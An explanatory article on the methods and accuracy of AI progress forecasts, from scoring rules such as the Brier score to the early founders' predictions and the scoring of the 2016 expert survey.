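# Accuracy and bias of forecasts of AI progress in periods of rapid change

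## How forecasts of AI progress are made and scored

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by some date, or about their future effects on the world. People have published such claims since the 1950s. Some name the year machines will match human beings. Others make narrower claims, giving a probability or a number, such as the best score any system will reach on an exam by the end of next year. Enough of the dates have now passed to compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Meteorologists call this comparison verification, and many of the tools for it come from them because they issue forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right.

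### Four ways of forecasting

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to ask the people who build the systems. Survey organisers send the same questionnaire to hundreds or thousands of researchers and report the median answer. Respondents give either the probability that a milestone will be reached by a given year or the year by which they think it will have a given probability of being reached. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, lists respondents' first-hand knowledge of the technical problems as an advantage of surveys. However, people with high expectations of a field may be more likely to work in it, the wording of a question can shift the answers by decades, and researchers who are good at building AI systems may not be good at estimating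 the probability of future events.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold let anyone enter a forecast, and combine the entries into one figure. Some reward accuracy with a score, while others run a market in which the price serves as the probability. A tournament is a set of such questions, often with prizes. For example, in 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Platform forecasts change soon after news breaks, while an annual survey can't be updated until its next round, and others can check the platforms' record on short-term, well-specified questions. Platforms do less well on questions that resolve decades from now, partly because a bettor's money stays locked up until then.

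Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and extending it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a typical example, forecasts scores on three tests of AI agents, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. It fits the curve to frontier models only. If release date is on the horizontal axis, for example, a model counts as frontier only if no earlier model scored higher. Trend extrapolation is convenient because it needs no theory of why the trend exists, but it does not show when the trend will end.

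In the remaining method, a modeller estimates how much computing power a given ability would require, often from an estimate for the human brain, and then projects when money and better chips will make that amount affordable. Modellers have to write down every assumption, so a critic can dispute one number at a time. But the numbers are very uncertain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and as Sarma and colleagues note, modellers assume, though nobody has demonstrated it, that a brain's worth of computing would be enough.

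### What a scorable question needs

A forecast made by any method can be scored only if its question has a quantity, a date and a rule for resolving it, or deciding the answer once the outcome is known. "Will AI soon be much better at mathematics?" has none of these. "What will be the highest score on the official leaderboard of this benchmark on 30 June?" has a quantity and a date, but its rule must also cover whether a system may search the web, how many attempts it gets and who must confirm the result. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems.

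Forecasts of "human-level AI" are hard to score because the term has no single definition. Sarma and colleagues list several definitions in use, including systems that do most economically valuable work, systems with the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, and systems that automate AI research itself. The forecast date may also refer to when the ability first exists in a laboratory, when it comes into wide use, or when its effects show in the economy. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Forecasting platforms write resolution rules for such questions, but to do so they have to choose a narrower target, which is easier to reach and probably makes their forecast dates earlier.

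Until people agree that an event has happened, forecasts of its date can only be shown to be too early. A forecast of human-level machines by 2000 was plainly too early, but a forecast of 2060 cannot be shown to be too late until the machines exist. A tally of errors made before then would suggest that forecasters always expect progress too soon. Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid this problem because the actual score is known on the closing date and can be above or below the forecast. However, test questions can leak into training data, and developers can tune a system for a particular test, so a forecast can be scored exactly even when it is unclear how much ability the benchmark score represents.

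### Calibration, the Brier score and the log score

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was good, because an event with a 30% chance may well happen. Probability forecasts therefore have to be checked many at a time. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster can still be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be rainy.

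The Brier score takes account of both things, whether the probabilities match the frequencies and whether they separate the events that happen from those that do not. For each question one takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares the gap, and averages over the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

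Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of a forecaster who was certain and wrong every time. Suppose a forecaster answered five questions about the coming year, all of them invented here:

| Question | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes 80% on a coding benchmark | 90% | happened | 0.01 |
| An AI company doubles its revenue | 70% | happened | 0.09 |
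| A system wins a mathematics contest | 20% | happened | 0.64 |
| A robot taxi service opens in ten new cities | 60% | did not happen | 0.36 |
| A training run uses ten times the previous record of computing power | 10% | did not happen | 0.01 |

The gaps add up to 1.11, and more than half of that total comes from the mathematics contest. The score is 0.222, not much better than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to every question.

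The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything else. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, she can expect a worse score of 0.30. In general, stating f while believing p adds (f − p)² to her expected score, so any departure from her belief makes it worse. Brier summed over both "rain" and "no rain", so his original scale runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern one. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19, whereas a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

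Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good score without any skill. A forecaster who gives every event on a long list a 1% chance scores about 0.01 if 1% of them happen.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, the 90% forecast for the coding benchmark scores −0.11 and the 20% forecast for the mathematics contest scores −1.61. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% instead of 1% raises the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998, but lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. This matters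 for AI because many people had dismissed some of the most interesting events as unlikely. Published log scores often have a different zero point. In the Metaculus figures that Open Philanthropy analysed, zero is the score of a forecaster who spreads the probability evenly over the whole range, and anything above it is better than chance.

### Bias, scatter and the direction of errors

None of these scores shows whether a forecaster tends to guess too high or too low. Suppose that four benchmarks all end the year at 60%. Anna had forecast 50%, 52%, 48% and 50%. She was too low every time, by ten points on average, and this consistent error in one direction is called systematic bias. Ben had forecast 40%, 80%, 45% and 75%. His errors average zero, so he shows no systematic bias, but he missed by 17.5 points on average and was less accurate than Anna. Anna's error is also more useful to discover,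 because readers can correct for it by adding ten points to her forecasts.

Showing that forecasts are biased in one direction requires many questions, and these should not all depend on the same event. If a single unexpected model release decides twenty benchmark questions, twenty forecasts that are too low are closer to one error than to twenty independent errors.

Calling forecasts "too slow" or "too fast" is clearer than using the more common terms "pessimistic" and "optimistic". A forecast is too slow if it predicted less progress by a given date than occurred, or a later date for a milestone than the actual one, and too fast if it predicted more progress or an earlier date. Open Philanthropy uses "optimism" for the expectation of fast progress, but a person who dreads fast progress would call the same forecast pessimistic. "Overestimate" is also ambiguous, since overestimating the years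 until a milestone means underestimating progress.

The direction of bias can depend on what people are forecasting, in which case an average over all forecasts is misleading. For each resolved question in its tournament, Open Philanthropy looked at where the true value fell within the range that forecasters had thought possible. If forecasts are unbiased, these positions should be spread evenly across the range. They were spread evenly over all 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023, which gave no sign of bias overall. But benchmark scores rose faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than forecast. This difference is only suggestive about AI's wider effects, because some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

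### Two baselines to beat

A score also needs a reference for comparison. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines skill as the improvement over a reference forecast. For the Brier score, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference's score. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so the invented forecaster with a score of 0.222 has a skill of 0.11.

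Two natural reference forecasts for a quantity that develops over time are that it will stay the same and that it will continue its recent trend. The no-change forecast is often hard to beat. The course chapter *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* gives the example of deportations from the United States, which numbered 332,227 in 2016 and 337,287 in 2018, although the president in 2018 had promised many more. But the no-change forecast can also fail badly, as it did for Covid cases in early 2020. A trend forecast would have done better there, but only if the forecaster chose the right quantity to extend. A line through the number of free intensive-care beds in late February would have shown almost nothing, and a line through the logarithm of the case count gave far higher and more accurate numbers than a line through the count itself.

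The trend baseline itself involves some judgement. Even so, if a forecaster predicts AI progress less accurately than a straight-line extrapolation of last year's data, their reasoning has added nothing, however well informed it was.

### When money and computing power grow suddenly

Both baselines become inaccurate when the pace of progress changes. Suppose the computing power behind the largest AI systems has doubled every year for a decade, and investors then pay for it to quadruple every year. A forecaster who extends the old trend for three years expects an eightfold increase, but the actual increase is sixty-fourfold. Fitting a new curve each year helps only slowly, because most of the data points still come from the slower period. The old data also contain no information about the spending decisions that a few company boards are about to make.

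Forecasts can just as easily overestimate the pace of change. According to *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, the computing power used in the largest AI experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, a pace that would have consumed the world's entire hardware budget within six or seven years. A later footnote to the chapter compares two successive record-holders and finds growth nearer to twofold a year, so extrapolating the tenfold rate would have greatly overestimated growth.

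Small errors in a growth rate also compound. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown between fourfold and sixfold a year since 2010. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by 1,024 and sixfold growth by 7,776. In a model that derives a date from inputs, this uncertainty shifts the forecast date by years. If some ability needs a thousand times more computing power than today's largest training run, it arrives after five years at the fourfold rate, after just under four at the sixfold rate, and after ten if growth falls to a doubling each year.

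### Why benchmark scores mislead the eye

Even perfectly steady progress looks uneven when one reads it off a benchmark, since a score cannot go below 0% or above 100%. It helps to think in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A system that solves 80% of the tasks has odds of 4 to 1. Suppose that every step of progress doubles the odds:

| Score before | Odds before | Odds after | Score after | Gain in points |
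|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 67% | 17 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 89% | 9 |

The step is the same size in each row, but the gain at 50% is about nine times the gain at 2%. Over many steps, the score follows an S-curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top.

Real benchmark scores roughly follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve as models improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assumed that the log odds of a correct answer equal α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope specific to the benchmark. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, their odds of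 a correct answer would double every year on a benchmark with a slope of 1.26. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of curve to relate the share of problems a model solves during training to the logarithm of computing power.

A forecaster who extends a straight line along an S-shaped curve will predict too little progress at first and too much later. If a score starts at 2% and its odds double at each step, the next three scores are 3.9%, 7.5% and 14%. A line through these scores rises about four points a step and reaches 30% after four more steps, when the actual score is 72%. The score rises from 40% to 72% in the last two of those steps, and a line extended at that rate reaches an impossible 105% after another two, when the actual score is 91%.

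Fitting an S-curve is better than fitting a line, but it does not remove the difficulty. While all models still score near the floor, it is hard to tell from their scores when the steep part will begin. Ho and colleagues think this causes their method to make the newest benchmarks look harder than they are, which would tend to make forecasts too slow. The top and bottom of the curve are also uncertain. Blind guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep the best possible score below 100%. MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in 57 subjects, shows the middle and top of the curve. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best language model scored about 43% in 2020 and 86.4% in 2023, which means the odds of a correct answer doubled about three times, and the leading models then clustered in the high 80s.

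Near the top of a benchmark's scale, progress can look like a standstill. A system that goes from 98% to 99% gains only one point but halves its failures. If a task takes a hundred steps in a row and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of completing it rises from 13% to 37%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) calculates that each halving of the error takes about 90 times more training compute, under one standard estimate of how performance grows with compute. The paper also points out that many bounded measures have an unbounded counterpart, such as the number of nines in a system's reliability or the length of task it can complete. Progress on these counterparts can continue even though the benchmark score cannot rise above 100%.

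## Predictions from the 1950s to 2011: the early booms

Most of the well-known early forecasts of AI progress came from the field's founders, and when they gave dates, the dates were too early. In November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a speech to the Operations Research Society of America that he had written with Allen Newell, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist reprints in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). A computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

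The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Its deadline was 1967, and it came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Simon's evidence in 1957 was a handful of programs. One told the letters A and O apart, one proved theorems, one played checkers fairly well, and several played rudimentary chess. A chess expert who had read about the program behind the prediction recalls laughing at the prediction, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, although he misdates the speech to 1956.

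Simon also predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite a 1965 book for this, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which puts its deadline in 1980. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service. But people can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do every job, so the list does not weaken the technical claim, though it does show that Simon did not expect machines to replace people everywhere. In 1980, machines still could not do all the work that people could.

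Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting that a machine would match an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains enough plain errors (it calls Alan Turing "Ronald") that the quotation is too unreliable to count against him.

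The British mathematician I. J. Good revised his AI forecasts in print. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to bring about an explosive development in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

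The founders' forecasts may have been so far off partly because they overestimated what chess would reveal about intelligence. Muehlhauser cites a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, in which early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect. Deep Blue later played better than any human but had no general intelligence. The founders may also have underestimated how much computing power they needed. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. He went on to bet that the 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, and John Pierce of Bell Labs asked him how long they would have to wait. By one estimate, a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

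### Funding before and after the Lighthill report

In the 1950s and 1960s, the US government gave large sums to research institutes, including RAND, where Newell did part of his work. It also paid for research on machine translation. In 1963 John McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project. The roboticist Hans Moravec later described its goal as a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

Some of this funding had already ended when Minsky wrote about "a generation". In 1966 an advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody was likely to soon, and the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Funding for neural networks dwindled after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple versions could not do.

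The turning point in Britain was a survey of AI research by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician. According to McCarthy's 1973 review, the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research, requested the survey. Lighthill finished it in July 1972, and the council published it as *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973). The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time.

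These cuts make the forecasts harder to judge, since the founders may have assumed that funding would continue. But the cuts probably explain little of the error. Simon's chess deadline had passed six years before the Lighthill report appeared. Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively when he visited as a freshman in 1974, but when he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems were "looking more difficult". Historians also disagree about how deep the slump was. Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, counts the years from about 1975 to 1985 as boom times because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

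### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The applications were mostly expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. The first commercial success, R1, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report.

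The new money seems to have prompted few forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser reports that the largest studied set of such forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. He concludes that the excitement was about useful narrow programs. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers who remembered the 1960s warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter".

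Ten years after Japan's plan, nobody had computers that were intelligent in the founders' sense, although "intelligent computers" is too vague a target to score exactly. Expert systems saved Digital money, which shows that AI could become commercially valuable with little progress towards general intelligence.

### A poll of researchers in 1972

The founders' statements show what a few prominent people were willing to publish. The only poll of a wider group from the period is in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), which reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The poll is the earliest of the 19 surveys on human-level AI that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts.

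Respondents to a poll reported by Michie estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years, and 42% answered more than 50. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the same split in *Michie Survey* but adds that almost all respondents expected to wait more than 20 years, which seems inconsistent with the 27%. It is unclear who ran the poll, and Michie gave few details of the method.

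The 50 years ended in 2022. The 27% clearly predicted too early a date, and so did the 32%, unless the language models of 2022 count as adult human intelligence, which few people thought they did. The largest group, which answered "more than 50 years", was right, but that answer is easy to get right because it has no upper limit. The median answer was between 1992 and 2022, so the typical respondent was also too early, but by less than Simon or Good. This may be partly because the poll took place after the disappointments of the late 1960s. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of development.

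### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

AI Impacts estimated in 2018 that there were about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI. The collection that researchers have studied most closely contains 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed them in *How We’re Predicting AI* and found that only 95 could be read as giving a date for human-level AI.

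Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. He used the midpoint of a range, and the median when several experts answered. When someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it. The resulting years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common.

Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They found no support for the claim that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions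 Dataset*, gave a similar result. If people placed AI at the end of their own lives, older people would expect it sooner, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time was only −0.017.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column when they reached their most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions. The column recorded how a person had arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" in it meant roughly an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. As a result, the inventor Ray Kurzweil counted as an expert in one row and a non-expert in another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures, which the table combines with medians from AI Impacts. "AGI researchers" are people working on artificial general intelligence,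 meaning systems with human-like breadth.

| Group | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups are small (the medians for futurists and for others are each based on six predictions), but the 18-year gap between the medians of the two groups of researchers suggests that people who choose to work on human-level AI expect it sooner. It is too early to tell which group is more accurate, since all these median dates are still in the future.

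AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and by adding some missing predictions, which left 65. The predicted time to AI was similar in predictions made before and after 2000, but in all six from before 1980 it was shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so by luck 1.6% of the time. This calculation treats the six as independent, but the early researchers talked to one another. Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view.

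### Are AI forecasts always too fast?

Muehlhauser examined a common inference from this history, that because AI has always disappointed, current forecasts are likely to be too fast as well. The record supports this inference for the founders' dated predictions but gives much weaker support for it as a general rule, mainly because so few of the predictions have come due. Of the 95 in the original collection, 15 had failed by 2012, and the rest had not yet been proved right or wrong.

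The failed predictions are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose ten people in 1970 predicted human-level AI in 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years. By 2012, four of them had been proved wrong. Those four had expected to wait 25 years on average, compared with 55 for the whole group, so anyone who looked only at the failures would underestimate how long the group expected to wait. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed predictions had much the same waiting times as the others, and took this as a sign that recent predictions might suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that early predictions with short waiting times are bound to be over-represented among failures, so the similarity is poor evidence that predictors have not changed.

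People also remember forecasts selectively. Simon's twenty-year forecast is famous because it was wrong, while few people quote Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Most early AI publications gave no view on timing, and Muehlhauser thinks the more sceptical scientists may have had less reason to write about it.

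People who volunteer a date, as company leaders do today, also differ from people who answer a questionnaire. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from roughly similar groups, about half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave about the same dates, with a typical difference of around a decade. The collection is also narrow, since by Muehlhauser's count 46 of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. MIRI commissioned the collection and had created the website where many of the interviews appeared.

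Milestones that have since been reached give a fairer test of whether forecasts were too early or too late. In chess, the errors went both ways. In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy bet £1,250 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and Standpoint recounts that he won the bet in 1978. But Levy had also underestimated progress by dismissing an electronic world champion as science fiction. *ComputerChess History*, in a preface from about 1990, described the defeat of the world champion as "in sight", which was about right. In a 1989 interview translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, Kasparov, then the world champion, called the idea of a computer as world champion "ridiculous", eight years before he lost to one.

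## The 2016 survey of AI researchers and the deep learning boom

Besides chess, the early record has few milestones with dates, but the deep learning boom produced many more. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a yearly contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The winning network used deep learning, a method of training networks with many layers of simple units on large amounts of data. Technology companies hired people who knew the method and bought their start-ups. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Less than two months later, AI Impacts began asking machine learning researchers what they expected AI to achieve next and when.

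### Who answered the survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. Because people with strong views about the future of AI might have been more likely to respond, the invitation did not mention the subject, and the questionnaire took only 12 minutes. Respondents had spent less time in the field than a sample of non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations. This probably matters little, since neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. Respondents were aware of the boom, with 67% saying that progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first and 10% saying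 the opposite.

The dates the researchers gave for human-level AI are still in the future, but the survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee, winning the World Series of Poker, and writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of each milestone. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, with no need for a product or a customer.

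Each respondent saw four of the milestones, chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people considered each one. About half of them named the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, while the rest gave probabilities for fixed dates. A milestone date from this survey therefore reflects the views of about 20 of the 352 respondents.

### From three answers to a probability

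Scoring a forecast requires a probability for a particular year, but respondents rarely gave one for exactly that year. For the milestone of handling telephone banking as well as human operators, for example, the median answers were a 10% chance within three years, 50% within six and 90% within ten. The chance within five and a half years has to be estimated from those answers.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%, and its two parameters set how soon and how steeply it rises. They chose the parameters that brought the curve closest to the three points and then averaged the curves of all respondents. For someone who answered three, six and ten years, the curve gives a probability of about 43% after five and a half years. *Forecasting AI Progress* points out that the method cannot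 represent the belief that something may never happen, because the curve always approaches 100%.

### The scoring published in 2023

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the milestones with the state of AI in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to do the work, he looked up what the researchers had forecast for five and a half years. He used only the answers from people who had named years, and he did not fit curves. He rounded down to the last probability whose date had passed, so telephone banking counted as a 10% forecast. (Four milestones had not even reached 10%, and he rounded these up.)

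The median respondent had given eight of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being met by that date. AI had met four of those eight, and six of the other 24. The table shows the eight milestones and the six that were met early, with what each adds to the Brier score.

| Milestone | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Forecast as scored | Met by February 2023 | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
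| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | no | 0.25 |
| Beat the best players at StarCraft II | 2, 5, 10 | 50% | no | 0.25 |
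| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2, 5, 10 | 50% | no | 0.25 |
| Fold laundry | 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | no | 0.25 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | yes | 0.81 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | yes | 0.81 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | yes | 0.81 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | yes | 0.81 |
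| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | 10% | yes | 0.81 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | yes | 0.81 |

AI had not met the other 18 milestones, which had forecasts of 10%, so each adds 0.01. The total is 6.80, and dividing it by 32 gives a score of 0.21.

Levermore first published a score of 0.19, but readers persuaded him to change two verdicts. He changed StarCraft II from met to unmet because DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players but could not reliably beat the very best. He also changed the explanation of game moves from unmet to met, because ChatGPT could explain its moves in chess and Scrabble. Only this second change moved the score, to 0.21. The StarCraft correction did not affect it, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met.

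### How good is a score of 0.21?

Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. He found that multiplying their forecast time to every milestone by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing it by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Even multiplying or dividing by 1.2 made the score worse, at 0.25 and 0.24 respectively, so the researchers seem to have judged the overall pace well. He estimated that they had expected about nine milestones to be within reach by then, and he counted ten.

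He also randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones, which gave 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. But that figure comes from a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which, could have given each a 28% chance. This simpler baseline is harder to beat, with a score of 0.216. The researchers' score of 0.2125 is less than 2% better, so they showed almost no skill in the sense weather forecasters use the word, which is improvement over a baseline. They did have a small advantage in ranking the tasks, but they lost most of it by giving only a 10% chance to six milestones that were met.

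Rounding down explains little of this. Levermore warned that it penalised the researchers unfairly, but linear interpolation between the median answers gives a score of about 0.22 on the same verdicts. Rounding hurt the researchers' score on the Python milestone but helped it on telephone banking, where it lowered the forecast from 43% to 10%, closer to the outcome.

His other caveats are more serious. He called his verdicts somewhat subjective and was 90% confident that between 7 and 15 milestones had been met. He judged whether software translated as well as an untrained bilingual person partly by asking bilingual friends. He also counted only what laboratories had shown in public, whereas the survey had asked what they could do if they tried. Angry Birds may have stayed unbeaten because few laboratories cared about it, in which case the forecast was more accurate than its score suggests.

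With so few milestones, reversing the verdict on any milestone given a 10% chance moves the score by 0.025, more than the difference between the researchers' score and that of the flat 28% forecast. The most disputed verdict is on the high-school essay, which Levermore judged unmet. In the comments on his post, a reader objected that teachers were already receiving suspiciously good work from students. He answered that one history teacher had marked two ChatGPT essays at 9 out of 20 or lower, and another teacher then gave an essay on whaling and the industrial revolution 5 out of 9. He later wrote that GPT-4, released that March, probably met the criterion. If the essay counts as met, the researchers score 0.24 and the flat 28% forecast scores 0.23.

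### Were the researchers "just right"?

Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, gave the most favourable reading of the survey. He dated each achievement and compared it with the year by which the median respondent had given it a 50% chance. He found six forecasts too slow and six too fast, and called the researchers' overall view of progress "just right". His table is a little less even, with six too slow, two exact, and seven or eight too fast, depending on whether a delay of half a year counts as a miss. It is still consistent with his main point that the errors went in both directions.

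But the errors that cancelled out were large. By Alexander's dates, the six forecasts that were too slow missed by four or five years, though they looked only ten years ahead. The largest of these errors were for writing Python code and producing new camera angles, which the median respondent expected in 2026 and AI did in 2021. The largest errors in the other direction were for Angry Birds and StarCraft II, milestones that were forecast for 2020 and still unmet when Alexander wrote.

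The two groups also cover different kinds of tasks. The six too-slow forecasts all concern language, code, speech or images, while the four unmet milestones in the table are three games and laundry. Levermore noticed the same split, with AI moving faster than the researchers expected in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics. The accuracy of the average forecast would have been little help to a publisher who relied on the survey in 2016 and prepared too late, or to a laundry company that prepared too early.

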